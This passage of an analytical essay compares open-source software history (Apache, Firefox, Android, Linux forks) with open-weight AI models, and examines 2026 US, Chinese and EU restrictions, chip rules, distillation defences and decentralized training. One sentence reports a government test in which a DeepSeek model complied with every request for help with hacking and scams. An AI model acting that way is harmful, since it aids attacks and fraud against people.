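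Netcraft's *November 2005 Web Server Survey* (2005) gives Apache 69.4% of active sites and Microsoft 24.3%. Microsoft never dominated the web server market, and Apache's main achievement was to keep it from doing so. That mattered because nearly everyone then used Microsoft's browser. If most sites had also used its server, Microsoft could have changed how browser and server communicated so that other companies' products worked badly, though nobody can know whether it would have.

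Apache no longer leads among active websites. Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) reports that Cloudflare comes first with 23.5% of them, and Apache has 12.1%. Apache and nginx, a newer open-source server, run on 63% of the computers that serve websites, and Microsoft's server runs on 6%. Many site owners run an open-source server and put Cloudflare's network in front of it to speed up delivery and block attacks. They can change the server program whenever they like, but visitors still reach their sites through Cloudflare.

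### Firefox and Android

Microsoft included Internet Explorer with Windows at no extra charge, so a free competitor couldn't undercut its price. But users suffered from slow development, waiting five years for version 7 after Microsoft released version 6 in 2001.

Firefox grew out of code that Netscape, Microsoft's defeated rival, began publishing in 1998. The project started slowly, and Lerner and Tirole found only about two dozen postings from outside developers. They suspected the most exciting work was already done and that programmers didn't trust a company to keep the code open. Mozilla released Firefox in November 2004, and people downloaded it 100 million times in its first year, according to Statista's *Chrome Beats Firefox in Battle for No. 2*.

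The table's figures come from Wikipedia's *Browser wars* for 2001, Statista for 2004, StatCounter's *Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser falls below 50% of worldwide market* (2010), and TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) for 2026. These sources measure use differently, so only the large changes mean much.

| Date | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 96% | Not yet released | Not yet released |
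| November 2004 | 90% | Just released | Not yet released |
| September 2010 | 49.9% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| July to September 2026 | Discontinued | 3.7% | 68.6% |

Firefox showed that people would leave Internet Explorer for something better, and Google gained most from this. Google builds Chrome on Chromium, an open-source project it leads, and Microsoft rebuilt its browser on Chromium in 2020. Microsoft can alter its copy, but Google has the most influence over what goes into the next version of Chromium. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

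On phones, Firefox has 0.66% of traffic, and Android is part of the reason. Google publishes Android's core code under a permissive licence, which made it very hard for Microsoft to sell phone makers an operating system. But outside China, few people want an Android phone without the Play Store, Maps and Google's other closed apps. Many apps from other companies rely on Google Play Services, a closed program that handles functions such as location and notifications.

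Google licenses its apps separately from Android's open-source code and attaches conditions. In July 2018 the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion, which a court later reduced slightly. The Commission found that manufacturers who wanted Google's apps could not sell even one device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. This condition had discouraged several large manufacturers from using Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android.

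In 2000, Lerner and Tirole warned that a participant could "hijack" an open project by adding a valuable part with closed interfaces. Once other developers write programs for those interfaces, having the open code isn't enough to compete. An AI company could do much the same by publishing a model's weights while keeping control of the app and tools that people use with it.

In 2019, American export restrictions cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps. Huawei could still use Android's public code, but its sales outside China fell sharply. Inside China, where Google's services were mostly unavailable, manufacturers had built their own app stores and could use Android without Google. Android's open code therefore made companies independent of Google only where someone else supplied the services.

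### Who writes Linux, and why

Paid developers, rather than volunteers, now write most of the changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers in the February 2026 release. Developers with no employer wrote 3.9% of the changes, and developers whose employment is unknown wrote another 9.8%. Even if all of them were volunteers, paid developers wrote about 86%. Microsoft's staff wrote 3.0%, nearly as much as the known volunteers.

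The Linux Foundation (2017) reported that unpaid developers made 8.2% of contributions to the Linux kernel, down from 11.8% in its 2014 report. It attributed the decline to a shortage of kernel developers, which leads companies to soon hire anyone who shows the necessary skill.

No company dominates the writing of Linux. Intel contributed the most changes to the February release, with 11.1%, and the ten largest corporate contributors wrote about half. Approval is more concentrated, with staff at Meta, Google, Intel and Arm handling 40% of it. The maintainers who accept other people's changes work mainly for large companies. Meta's employees wrote only 2.6% of the changes but approved 11.8%.

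IBM made the best-known early investment when it promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. The Linux Foundation says IBM assigned 1,500 engineers to Linux as part of the campaign. Vaughan-Nichols, in *IBM and Linux*, is more sceptical about the $1 billion figure. Analysts told him it also covered work on AIX, IBM's own version of Unix, and IBM confirmed that it included marketing and sales but wouldn't provide a breakdown. An IBM executive claimed the company had recouped most of the money within a year through sales of software and machines, but IBM didn't publish the figures needed to check this.

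Lerner and Tirole set out to explain why anyone would write code and give it away. In their account, a programmer takes part if

immediate benefit − cost + later benefit > 0

Programmers who contribute to open-source software might benefit immediately by fixing a fault that interferes with their own jobs. The later benefit is mostly reputation, which can lead to a better job or to investors. Reputation is a stronger motive when other people can see the work and when the work reveals the programmer's talent. Open source does well on both counts because anyone can read a contribution and judge how hard the problem was. The later hiring of volunteer kernel developers fits this theory very well.

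Companies contribute mostly because free software helps them sell something else. This complement strategy also leads some of them to release models. Lerner and Tirole expected company support to stay limited without a consortium, since each company could wait for the others to pay. They were too pessimistic about Linux, probably because much of the work benefits whoever does it. Suppose Intel spends $2 million adding Linux support for a new processor and, as a result, sells $10 million more of them at a good profit. It will do the work even if nobody else contributes.

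### Carrying on without the owner

Anyone who dislikes how an open-source project is run can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it separately. Apache's founders did this when the developers in Illinois stopped responding to them. But forking divides the programmers and makes other companies support two versions. Several incompatible versions of Sendmail, a program that delivers email, coexisted from the 1980s until 1993, when its original author rewrote it and most users returned to his version.

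Oracle's purchase of Sun led to two forks. Sun owned MySQL, a popular database, and OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. Michael Widenius, who had co-created MySQL, started MariaDB in 2009 because he didn't trust Oracle with the original. In September 2010, many of OpenOffice's developers left to start LibreOffice, and the main Linux distributors soon adopted it. Oracle gave up on OpenOffice the next year and donated the code to the Apache Software Foundation.

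Recent forks have been responses to licence changes. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the terms of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computers, so that competitors could no longer build rival services on new versions. Some of those competitors copied the last open version, and about six weeks later the Linux Foundation took on their fork, OpenTofu. The company behind Redis, a fast database, made a similar change on 20 March 2024. The Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey eight days later, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. In May 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again. HashiCorp kept its new terms, so a fork doesn't always make the owner reverse the change, but it does give users an open-source alternative.

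Valkey was a victory for large companies more than for small ones. Redis had changed its licence because cloud companies were selling its software without paying, and those companies had enough engineers to keep developing it themselves. Moonshot has a similar aim in requiring large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign an agreement. A host that refuses could keep serving the earlier Kimi K2.6, which has looser terms, just as Amazon could keep using the last open version of Redis. But it would have to train a successor itself to match K3.

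### What is different about a model

A programmer with the source code of Linux can find the line that causes a fault, change it and rebuild the system on a laptop. Most commercial software comes only as machine code, which is very hard to read or alter. Open weights are somewhere in between. Nobody can point to the number that makes a model give a wrong answer, but anyone with the hardware can change its behaviour through further training. The Open Source Initiative points out that users would also need the code and training data to investigate the answer fully.

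Small contributions to software also accumulate more easily. By Corbet's figures, the February release of Linux changed about 750,000 lines, and a reader commenting on the article counted about 36 million in the whole kernel. So roughly 98% of the code carried over from the previous version, and a driver written ten years ago may still work with a few updates.

Fine-tuning doesn't usually accumulate like this. Suppose two teams adapt the same model with LoRA, one for medicine and one for law, and produce the additions B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. They can try to combine them as

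W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

but neither team trained its addition alongside the other's, so the combined model may be worse at both jobs. The K2 Team did merge five specialists successfully, though all five came from one team and the merged model needed more training. When a new base model arrives, its tables of weights may have different dimensions, and the old additions won't even fit. The teams would have to redo the training, but they could reuse their data, test problems and code. Those parts of an AI project can grow much as Linux did.

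Linux is expensive to develop too, although people most often distinguish open-weight models from it by the cost of the next version, which was Artzi's objection to the comparison. If each of IBM's 1,500 engineers had cost $150,000 a year, together they would have cost $225 million a year. By the estimates given earlier, renting the chips to pretrain K2-Horizon would cost about $3 million, and Apertus about $9 million.

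The bigger difference may be that companies can divide the cost of Linux into pieces that are each worth paying for. In the earlier example, Intel's $2 million of work on its own processor pays off regardless of what other companies do. A $2 million share of a frontier training run buys nothing unless others pay the rest, and companies would be tempted to free-ride, as they would with Lambert's proposed consortium. This makes a frontier model much harder to fund jointly than Linux, even if the two cost the same.

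AI may widen this gap by making programming cheaper. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that about 5% of the changes in Linux 7.2, released in August, were labeled as AI-assisted. If coding agents take over more of this work, a small group could maintain a fork that once needed hundreds of programmers, but the group would still need chips to pretrain a model.

Running costs also differ between open-source software and open models. Linux and Firefox ran on computers that people already owned, so a free copy was immediately useful. A small model can similarly run on a gaming card, but most users of the best open models depend on a hosting provider from the start. Linux users came to depend on hosts only gradually, as they moved to the cloud.

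### Which lesson survives

The history of open-source software supports the case for released weights in one important way, by showing that companies can pay for something that everyone is then free to keep. When the licences for Redis and Terraform changed, users kept the last open versions, and users of a downloaded model have the same protection. But Linux has lasted because many contributors work on the same code. If Intel left, others would still maintain most of the system. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Kimi's users would have a good model with no successor, unless somebody else had the money and skill to train one.

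These forks support the goal of decentralized training, since the ability to continue without an owner repeatedly protected users. They offer much less support for its method, because none of them depended on thousands of strangers lending computers. Lending a GPU to a training run doesn't teach someone how to organize the next one, whereas the forks succeeded because people who already understood the code left together, or because companies that relied on it assigned engineers to the work.

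Lending a GPU also does little for a person's reputation. By Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, contributors who can't show talent will want some other reward, which helps explain why Pluralis and Covenant AI planned to pay people who lend GPUs. People who write training code or good test problems can show talent, so ordinary open-source methods should work better for those jobs.

Fully open models, whose makers publish the data and code, are the most like Linux. If the university behind K2-Horizon changed its terms, another group could continue from the last open release. Several companies or a government could easily afford even the computing for a complete rebuild. Decentralized training would help such a group most if it couldn't rent a cluster but many hardware owners were willing to contribute. The right to fork a model matters far less at the frontier, where a single run may soon cost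 more than $1 billion, because few groups could afford to train the next version.

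## Restrictions on release, and decentralized training as a fallback

The programmers who forked Redis and Terraform needed only the permission that the old licences gave them, but people who publish or host a capable AI model may also need a government's permission. American and Chinese officials both considered restricting open weights in 2026. If they went ahead, pooled computers might become the main way to make new open models, provided enough people could legally take part.

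The US government at first chose not to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on internet policy, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The administration formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the category for model weights.

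### What American officials considered and what they did

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have restricted what American companies could export to them. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Security agencies discussed a public warning, and Commerce drafted rules under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four.

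Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and the campaign for restrictions resumed, this time with an accusation of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", which means secretly training on an American model's answers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he also defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

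*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. But by mid-October it had blacklisted none over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The administration had been similarly reluctant before Kimi K3 came out. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel from several departments had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

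Listing a developer might not have achieved much anyway. Axios says listing would effectively cut off American access, but Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is already on the list. Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have incorporated the company's models. Sanctions would probably do more, because they usually bar Americans from doing business with the target. Large American hosts then could not sign the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires.

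In August the White House settled, for now, the question of restricting American open models. Its new AI framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models.

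The clearest restriction so far covers only the government's own computers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them, including other companies' applications built on them. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July, though the department didn't make it public until 19 October. According to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), there was no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek. Private use remains legal (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

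Two proposals in Congress would go further, though neither was law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, as well as "derivative models", including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones. Based on Zhou's description, the Pentagon ban would probably cover Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which was built on an Alibaba model, and its INTELLECT-3, which was built on a Z.ai model.

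Just Security argues that the government should test Chinese models and publish the results before restricting them. Its author, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, takes the risks seriously. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in a US government test. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. The Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting such models. That would have far more effect than banning downloads, because most people can't run the best released models themselves.

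### What Beijing's draft would control

Chinese officials were considering export controls on AI models by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, lists the technologies that nobody could export, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. An analyst told the newspaper that "important" large models would fall into the restricted category, for which exporters need a licence. The effect of the controls will depend largely on which models officials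 count as important.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when someone deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a paid interface. They would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would go through simplified licensing, which *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes as automatic.

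These exemptions favor the wrong kind of access for a foreign user who worries about being cut off. They would make it easiest to use a service that its owner can later switch off. A new set of weights would need official approval, because the exemption for public technology covers only models that have already been published.

The draft has not stopped releases. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. On 22 October, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December.

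Even an automatic licence gives officials a chance to intervene. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is "making clear that it can" shut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that officials have had reason to allow releases because open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help startups attract money and staff, and undercut expensive American rivals. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because people in China who used a model to organize would still communicate on heavily monitored platforms. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for a crackdown.

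### The European Union's terms

The EU's AI Act allows developers to publish weights. The developer of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information about it to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, is exempt from the first two duties.

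The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models from the exemption if their licences restrict use above a certain scale or demand separate commercial terms. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore probably not qualify, because their licences require large hosts to sign an agreement. DeepSeek's models could qualify because they use the MIT licence.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. By the usual rule of thumb, training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third as much compute as the threshold. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and post-training adds to the total. The best open models are therefore reaching the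 amount of training compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

### Limits on chips and distillation

Governments can also reduce the number of open models by making them harder to train. In July, Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and both arrived in the autumn.

Since 19 November, suppliers have needed an American licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by renting chips in a third country.

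At the speed assumed earlier, 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 750 chips could do

750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in 100 days. That is enough to pretrain K2-Horizon in about twelve weeks, but DeepSeek-V4 would take nearly a year. So the rule leaves room for useful models while making the largest ones much harder to train on rented foreign chips.

The rule also affects countries other than China. Morrison Foerster explains that it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers. A Brazilian university could need US government approval to get the hardware to train its own model.

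The labs themselves have acted against distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Zhou, the defences Anthropic announced in October include a system to detect bulk extraction and a block on editing a conversation's history in ways that expose the model's reasoning. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says the measures cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90–99%. It admits the measures may disrupt legitimate users.

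Experts disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Just Security reports that Kratsios said Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days, in June and July, when Moonshot launched K3. That might have been long enough for some late fine-tuning, since K2-Horizon's whole post-training took 13 days, but a model as large as K3 must have been mostly finished when Fable 5 went on sale. Moonshot could have used older American models for longer. Uren reports that neither OpenAI's Ball nor Lambert thinks distillation explains K3's performance.

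The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. The News International reports that they expected their lag behind the American frontier to grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to distillation. If they are right, distillation keeps them several months closer to the frontier, but they could build good models without it.

The combined pressure may already be delaying releases. Z.ai had planned to launch GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model, in November. It released a smaller interim model instead, and GLM-5.5 may now slip into 2027. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) says the time between Moonshot's releases could increase from six months to twelve or more.

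### How the downloaded stock ages

Delays like these slow the release of new models but don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Even Just Security, which calls for tougher policies towards Chinese developers, acknowledges that a ban couldn't remove those copies. A ban on hosting could still prevent people without their own servers from using many of these models.

If releases stopped altogether, Mozilla's estimates of the lag and of closed models' progress would put the ratio between the tasks that closed and open models could handle after t months at

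2^((4.4 + t) / 5.5)

The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computation in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year.

| Months since the last release | Lag in months | Closed models' task length compared with open ones | Size of frontier training runs compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.7 times | 1 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 3.7 times | 2.2 |
| 12 | 16.4 | 7.9 times | 5 |
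| 24 | 28.4 | 36 times | 25 |

The two-year figures assume that both trends continue, which is far from certain. The downloaded models also wouldn't get worse. A clinic could go on using one to summarize patients' notes for years, though the model would have no information about new drugs unless someone added it.

The stock's effect on prices would weaken sooner. In the earlier example, the lab could charge at most $30 for a closed model worth $100 a month to the customer. If a better closed model were worth $150 and the open one stayed the same, the limit would rise to $80. It would stay at $30 for a customer who gained nothing from the better model.

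A slower flow of releases has a smaller effect. Suppose one developer supplies the best open model, and each new model is two months behind the frontier at release. With a release every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it grows to fourteen and averages eight. Doubling the interval would add three months to the average lag, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release.

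### Could a network replace the missing releases?

Decentralized training would be a real fallback if a network could keep producing new open-weight models once releases were restricted. These would have to be better than the last released base model, which anyone could already download. Matching that model is still a useful minimum, since a network that can't do so can't surpass it by training from scratch.

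DeepSeek-V4 is a fairly modest target, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly twice as many parameters. To do 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, a network would need about 260 peers as fast as those that trained Covenant-72B, each with eight B200s. If waste grew with the number of peers as it does for DiLoCo, the network would need about 490. Covenant AI never used more than 20 at a time. At $2.00 per GPU-hour, which is probably too low for a B200, running 490 peers for 100 days would cost about $19 million. A foundation or a government could pay that, but the network was supposed to avoid depending on that kind of patron.

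The computers would also need enough memory. Covenant's method requires every peer to hold the whole model. DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3,200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while eight B200s have only about 1,500 gigabytes of memory in total. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone. The network would have to train a smaller model or split the model between machines, as Pluralis does, but Pluralis has publicly tried this only with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

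More owners might volunteer their hardware if governments banned new releases, as many did for Folding@home during the pandemic. But a ban would probably attract far more owners of gaming PCs than owners of B200 servers, who can rent out spare ones. Epoch expects better methods and chips to help decentralized projects over time. If these improvements cut the computation needed by a factor of three a year, matching DeepSeek-V4 two years from now would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, only twice as much as Covenant-72B used. The resulting model would be equal to one that people had downloaded two years earlier.

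Continuing to pretrain the best model already released would make more sense. The network would start with everything that model had learned, and groups could also post-train it for particular jobs. This depends on developers having published base models before they stopped releasing weights, and fewer developers now publish them.

Data is a smaller problem than computing power. The makers of K2-Horizon, Apertus, Olmo and Nemotron have published training data, and nobody can withdraw that either. But it will go out of date, and defences against distillation would stop a decentralized network from learning from the newest closed models, as they stop Alibaba. The network could still train on answers from open models that have already been released, where their licences allow it.

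Skilled people may be harder to find. Each time K2-Horizon's training went wrong, somebody had to notice the problem and decide how far to roll the training back. Only a few groups have run a large training job over the internet, and Prime Intellect, one of the most experienced, has mostly moved on to other products.

Whether a decentralized network could legally publish its models depends on why other releases stopped. If companies closed their models to make more money, no law would stop the network from publishing its own. The network's models would also be legal if the US banned models because they came from China, unless they were built on a Chinese base model and the ban covered derivatives. But conventionally trained American or Swiss models would be legal too, and Ergo and Apertus are much closer to meeting the need for open models than any decentralized model.

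A law based on a model's capabilities or training computation would also apply to a model trained by a network. The EU's thresholds are based on the total computation used in training, regardless of how many machines or owners are involved. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model usually counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that Covenant-72B exceeds and Pluralis-8B does not. Under the same guidelines, the coordinator of a joint project usually has the legal duties. A network that tried to improve on DeepSeek-V4 by training a larger model from scratch would probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and take on the duties for systemic risk. It could still publish the weights if it met those duties, but the testing would cost money and somebody would have to be responsible for it.

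The American chip rule adds up computing power in a similar way. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share work as a unified whole, including through digital links. Splitting a job across several buildings therefore doesn't by itself reduce the computing power that the rule counts.

Decentralized training therefore works best as a fallback if companies decide for commercial reasons to stop releasing weights, a good base model is already openly available, and governments do not interfere with the network. Even then, the organizers would need many more servers than anyone has yet gathered for a decentralized run.

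### Would regulators lose track of training?

Some people worry that decentralized training would escape government control, because governments can easily find a giant data centre but not thousands of scattered computers. Epoch says many proposals for regulating AI assume internet-wide training will stay far behind the frontier. It concludes that decentralized projects limit which models governments can control, at least where enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres.

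Others think these runs are too small to matter. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, told Transformer for its 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the fears were overstated. They said only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even if they spread it over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing power from them. This argument mainly addresses multi-site training by large companies and is less relevant to a few hundred independent owners training a smaller model.

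The two views are compatible if they concern different sizes of model. Covenant-72B's training compute was about one-twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. At the twentyfold yearly growth that Epoch measured up to 2025, a decentralized run would reach the threshold in about a year. Growth has since slowed to less than threefold a year, and at that pace it would take nearly three years. Frontier runs were already far above the threshold in 2025, so regulators who care only about the largest models have little reason to worry about these networks.

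They have more reason to worry if smaller models become dangerous. Better methods let developers get more from the same computation every year, so an amount that produced a harmless model in 2026 might produce a capable hacking model in 2029. Transformer says that a shift towards reinforcement learning could also make training harder to monitor, because scattered machines can share that work more easily. But INTELLECT-2's small gains suggest that whether a developer publishes a strong base model still matters much more than what a network can add to it afterwards.
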